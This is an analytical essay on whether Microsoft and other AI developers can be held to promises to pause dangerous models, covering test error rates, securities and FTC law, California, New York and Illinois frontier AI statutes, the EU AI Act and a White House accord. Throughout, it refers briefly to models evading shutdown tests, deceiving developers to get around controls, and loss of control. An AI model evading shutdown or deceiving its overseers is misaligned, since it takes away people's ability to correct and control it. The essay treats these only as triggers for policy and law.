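A device that reliably stops dangerous models will also stop some safe ones. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 19 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. So 72% of the flagged models would be safe, even though the test classifies 95% of all models correctly.

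A second test would reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 18 dangerous models and two or three safe ones would fail both, and the share of alarms that were false would fall to about 12%. However, two dangerous models would now get through instead of one. In practice, the same odd feature of a model might cause errors in both tests, so the improvement would be smaller. A sensible rule might require a short pause after one failure and make the company forfeit the bond only if it continued after a second.

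Too many false alarms would also weaken the device. Engineers would treat a failed test as a nuisance, and directors would look for ways around it. A company with $20 billion at stake might choose easier tests, or skip one it feared it would fail. The contract would therefore have to specify who runs the tests and treat a missed test as a failure.

Deciding what should happen if rivals go ahead is harder. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later, Microsoft will have lost customers and the public may be only slightly safer. Some disasters become less likely when fewer companies run such a model, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong. Other disasters could result from the first release, regardless of which company makes it.

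An escape clause could release Microsoft from its promise once a rival had launched a comparable model. Microsoft would then give up less by making the pledge, so its board would be more willing to sign it. But the leading developers often release similar models within months of one another, so Microsoft could wait for the clause to apply. The promise would then delay the dangerous model by a few months and reward the first company willing to release one.

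A narrower clause could let Microsoft train a different model after a rival's release but still forbid it from using the one that failed the shutdown test. Microsoft could then try to catch up, but it could still lose the bond if the replacement also failed.

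## Who can hold a company to what it has said?

No general American law makes a company keep its public promises. Investors and consumer regulators can act when a company lies about its safety practices, but a company that openly abandons a pledge has usually not lied. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but the fines are far smaller than the cost of halting a model. The European Union, however, could fine Microsoft up to about $10 billion, which is close to the middle estimate of what a one-year halt would cost.

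### What a defrauded investor must prove

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, and investors can sue under it for damages. Suppose Microsoft announces in March that it has paused training a model that evaded shutdown, but its engineers continue the training and a newspaper reveals this in September. An investor who bought shares in June would have to prove six things to win a suit.

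| What she must prove | In the example |
|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement about something that matters to investors | Training never stopped |
| Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness | The executives who announced the pause knew that training was continuing |
| A connection with buying or selling securities | Microsoft made the announcement in public, where it could affect the share price |
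| Reliance | Courts presume that she relied on the market price, which reflects public statements |
| An economic loss | She paid more than the shares were worth |
| A link between the lie and the loss | The shares fell because the truth came out |

She could easily fail to meet the last requirement. If investors dislike halts, the shares might rise on the news that training never stopped, and she would have lost nothing. Her case would be much stronger if the news came out because the model had caused an accident.

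Before she can demand Microsoft's emails, her complaint must also set out facts that make an intent to deceive at least as likely as an innocent explanation. She would probably need a source inside the company.

### Vague praise, forecasts and facts

Courts usually dismiss suits over statements like "we take safety seriously," which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them to value a share. Hewlett-Packard was sued for promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was allegedly violating it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Washington State, held that such a code expresses aspirations and does not assure investors that everyone obeys it. Courts would probably treat Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models the same way.

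A reassuring statement is riskier when the company has contrary evidence. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing issued a press release calling the aircraft as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem that needed fixing. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC had less to prove than an investor would, because it relied on a provision that requires only negligence and no proof that anyone lost money. That provision applies when a company is selling securities, and Microsoft was preparing a large bond sale in October.

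Since 1995, federal law has protected companies' forecasts, including statements about management's plans. An investor can't recover damages over a forecast if the company labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it may not apply to Dario Amodei's safety promise on the day Anthropic listed.

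A promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it. In a 2001 case about a Hong Kong cable television business, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that had sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending not to honour it. But an executive who sincerely makes a promise and changes his mind two years later hasn't committed this kind of fraud.

Silence is usually lawful too. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company violates Rule 10b-5 by leaving something out only if the omission makes one of its statements misleading. After a failed shutdown test, Microsoft would therefore face less legal risk by saying nothing than by describing loss of control as something that might happen one day. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let a suit by Facebook's investors proceed partly because the company had told them that misuse of its users' data could harm the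 business when, they alleged, it already knew about Cambridge Analytica's misuse.

The AI cases of 2025 mostly concerned what a product could do. In January the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering for drive-through restaurants, had claimed its product eliminated human order-takers when most orders needed human help. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when overseas workers were making them by hand. In June Apple's shareholders sued over the company's statements about when Siri would get better AI features, a harder case because it involves a forecast. No American court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's promise to pause misled investors.

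Suleyman said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us." His remark would be a poor basis for a suit because it concerns future conduct and nobody has defined what "run away" means. The written pause clause has similar problems, since it also concerns future conduct and depends on Microsoft deciding that it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk.

An investor would do better to examine what Microsoft says it already does. According to its framework, Microsoft runs its early-warning tests during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. Microsoft also says that experts independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside evaluators. If Microsoft had skipped a round of tests or let the developers make that decision, it would have made a false statement of fact.

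### The FTC and deceptive promises

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It has long treated a published privacy policy as a promise, and it could treat a safety framework the same way.

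In 2002 Microsoft settled FTC charges that it had exaggerated the security of Passport, a service that stored people's passwords and payment details. The FTC acted because Microsoft had promised reasonable protections that it allegedly did not have, even though the agency knew of no actual break-in. Under a 20-year order, Microsoft agreed to maintain a security program and have it independently assessed every two years.

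The Passport case suggests that the FTC could challenge a false claim about AI testing before a disaster happens. But Microsoft paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can fine a company that breaks an order, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A bank choosing an AI model might well care whether Microsoft had tested it for dangerous behaviour, but few customers buy Office because of Suleyman's comments to Bloomberg.

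In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It does not appear to have led to a case, and it is unclear whether the FTC is examining Microsoft's safety claims.

### Three states turn a framework into a duty

California was the first state to make a developer's own framework enforceable. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing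 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have largely copied this approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a common template with the same main definitions and thresholds.

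| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Developers with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Material changes to the framework | Publish within 30 days, with reasons | The same | The same |
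| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats almost word for word California's duty to comply with the framework. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The penalties come from BillTrack50's summary of the amendments. New York's Department of Financial Services can enforce the act and write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the duties there may grow.

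Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express limit. The difference hardly matters for a company that sells AI through a worldwide cloud service.

All three laws let the developer decide most of what goes into its framework. The developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but none of the laws requires it to stop at a particular level of danger. But if the framework includes a promise to pause, breaking that promise violates the law.

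The amendment rule weakens this duty. SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not require a waiting period before the change takes effect. On a literal reading, Microsoft could delete its pause clause on Monday, resume training a dangerous model on Tuesday and explain itself almost a month later, and the state might have no violation to punish. The company would still have to disclose the deletion, which would look bad if it came just after an alarming test.

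SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks or how it manages them. The ban extends beyond statements in the framework, so it could cover an interview like Suleyman's. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Legislators added that exemption late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Suleyman could defend his remark by showing that, when he spoke, he reasonably expected Microsoft to keep its word.

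Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. A California court might also use the state's general unfair competition statute to order a company to obey the law, though SB 53 doesn't mention that remedy. An order to stop training would affect a company far more than the fine.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how unclear wording can protect a developer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. Microsoft's phrase about risks it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" would surely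 lead to a longer dispute than "high capability" did.

Outsiders will find it hard to detect violations of the California law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The agency keeps these summaries confidential. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls outside a test, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that evades shutdown in a planned safety test would therefore not count, even though a pause would do the most good at that point.

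Illinois tries to fix the detection problem by requiring independent audits. It was the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, which include following the framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so a company that ignored its own pause clause would have to hide that from the auditor.

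The Illinois law also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously and to share these reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors who have received such a report would find it much harder to defend an oversight suit by saying they didn't know.

These laws may not survive unchanged. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at challenging state AI laws he considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override all three state laws.

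### The European Union can order a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that none of the three state laws expressly gives officials.

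The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so nobody knows how readily it will use them. Ordering an American company to withdraw its best model would also cause a serious political dispute with Washington.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it that year. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

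The safety chapter comes closer to a stop pledge than any of the American laws. A signatory commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment by its own criteria, but it must set them in advance, using measurable levels of capability where it can. It must also give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can ask questions and demand information. Signing is voluntary, and any fine would be for violating the Act, not for breaking the code.

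The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. That requirement is largely why Microsoft added those two risks to its framework in February 2026. Microsoft wrote in its change log that it made the revision after the code and the American state laws became final.

### Do these laws cover Microsoft's own models?

Microsoft easily passes the $500 million revenue test, but it has not published how much computing power it uses to train its models. A rough estimate is possible for MAI-1-preview, an earlier model released for testing in August 2025. Microsoft said it trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors.

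An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, the processors together would have performed about 6 × 10^18 operations a second, or 5.2 × 10^23 a day. They would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 19 days and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 193 days. A run of two or three months would therefore have put the model above the European threshold and below the American one.

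The frontier model Microsoft is now developing is more likely to exceed 10^26 operations. SB 53 would apply from the start of training if Microsoft intended to use that much computing power. The company could not avoid the law by cancelling the training run early or keeping the model for its own staff.

Microsoft's smaller specialised models probably fall outside the American laws, however dangerous their capabilities. The EU's AI Act is more flexible because, as Kierans and colleagues explain, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 operations. One criterion is market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Microsoft could quickly reach that number through its cloud, but the Act's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models.

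SB 53 makes OpenAI responsible for its own models, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The law does not require a company that only hosts someone else's model to publish a framework for it. If OpenAI's framework allowed a model that Microsoft's staff thought too dangerous, these laws would not make Microsoft stop selling it.

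### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with no penalties or timeline. Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The accord asks for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting any problems fixed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as adding that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". None of the reported terms requires a company to stop training a model that fails an audit.

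The signatories were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Amazon has joined since.

Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but it may affect later cases under the laws on deception. Whether a company has hired an external auditor is a matter of fact, so if Meta hired none but told investors or customers that it had carried out the accord, the SEC or the FTC would have a specific false statement to pursue. Microsoft has avoided that small risk by not signing.

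### Testing Microsoft's words against each law

The table covers a hypothetical case in which Microsoft keeps training a model it had said it would pause, and the relevant laws apply to that model.

| Route | Suleyman's remark | The written pause clause | Possible cost to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' fraud suit | Weak, unless he knew that it was false when he said it | Weak, unless Microsoft falsely reports that it has paused | Compensation for buyers' losses, possibly billions |
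| FTC | Weak, because few customers relied on it | Stronger, because the FTC treats published policies as promises | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| State AI laws | Covered only by the ban on misleading statements | A legal duty while the clause remains in the framework | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | No direct effect | Evidence of which risks Microsoft considered unacceptable | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and possibly a withdrawal order |

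The state fines are too small to change a decision to continue training. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which Microsoft earns in profit about every four minutes. The middle estimate of the cost of a one-year halt was $9.5 billion, or 9,500 times that penalty. Even if prosecutors in all three states successfully argued that each day of training was a separate violation, the fines for a full year would total about $2.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the cost of stopping.

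The European fine, by contrast, could be large enough to stop a company that considered only money. The maximum of 3% of Microsoft's $331.8 billion revenue is almost $10 billion. In the middle case, continuing was worth $7.5 billion to Microsoft after allowing for the risk of an accident, so such a company would stop if it thought the chance of paying the maximum fine was above 75%. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company can spend years appealing.

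A fraud suit could cost even more. A 5% fall in Microsoft's shares would erase $184 billion. Investors who had bought a tenth of the shares during the deception could claim about $18 billion if they all suffered that loss, though most such suits settle for a small fraction of the claimed losses. Microsoft could avoid this liability by truthfully announcing that it had decided to continue, so securities law strongly discourages it from lying about a pause but gives it hardly any reason to pause.

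### Would tougher penalties just produce fewer promises?

A company that can lose money only by breaking a promise has an obvious way to protect itself, which is not to make one. Suppose that a voluntary pledge brings a company $500 million in goodwill, and that there is a 10% chance the pledge will one day require it to stop. Continuing would then be worth $7.5 billion. (The goodwill and the 10% are invented.)

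In this example, if breaking the pledge costs $1 million, the company will make the pledge and break it when the time comes, because its expected cost is only $100,000. Nobody should believe such a pledge. If breaking the pledge is sure to bring a $10 billion fine, the company would keep the pledge and give up $7.5 billion. That has an expected cost of $750 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company would never make the pledge.

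The evidence from Microsoft is mixed. Microsoft left its pause clause unchanged when it revised its framework in February 2026, a month after California made such clauses enforceable. But the fine is so small that Microsoft had little reason to remove the clause. Microsoft also lowered two other parts of the framework to the legal minimum. It dropped its own broader test of which models to cover, explaining in its change log: "Aligning the scope our framework to that of regulations". It also began reviewing the framework less often, to match its regulatory obligations.

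Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in the same month, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to have influenced a company of its size.

Supporters of these laws can reply that a developer can no longer say nothing. California requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and safeguards and to explain any material change, so a company that wants to promise less has to do it in public. This improves on a voluntary system, in which a company could quietly let its policy go out of date. But a company can satisfy the law with a framework that says it "may" pause, as Google's did in 2025. The Illinois audit could even reward such wording, since an auditor will find fewer deviations from a vague framework than from a precise one.

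Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to name at least one test result that leads to a halt, and by making companies wait several months before weakening that rule. None of the three states has done either. The EU's code comes closest because it requires signatories to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, but Microsoft's published framework still has none for loss of control.
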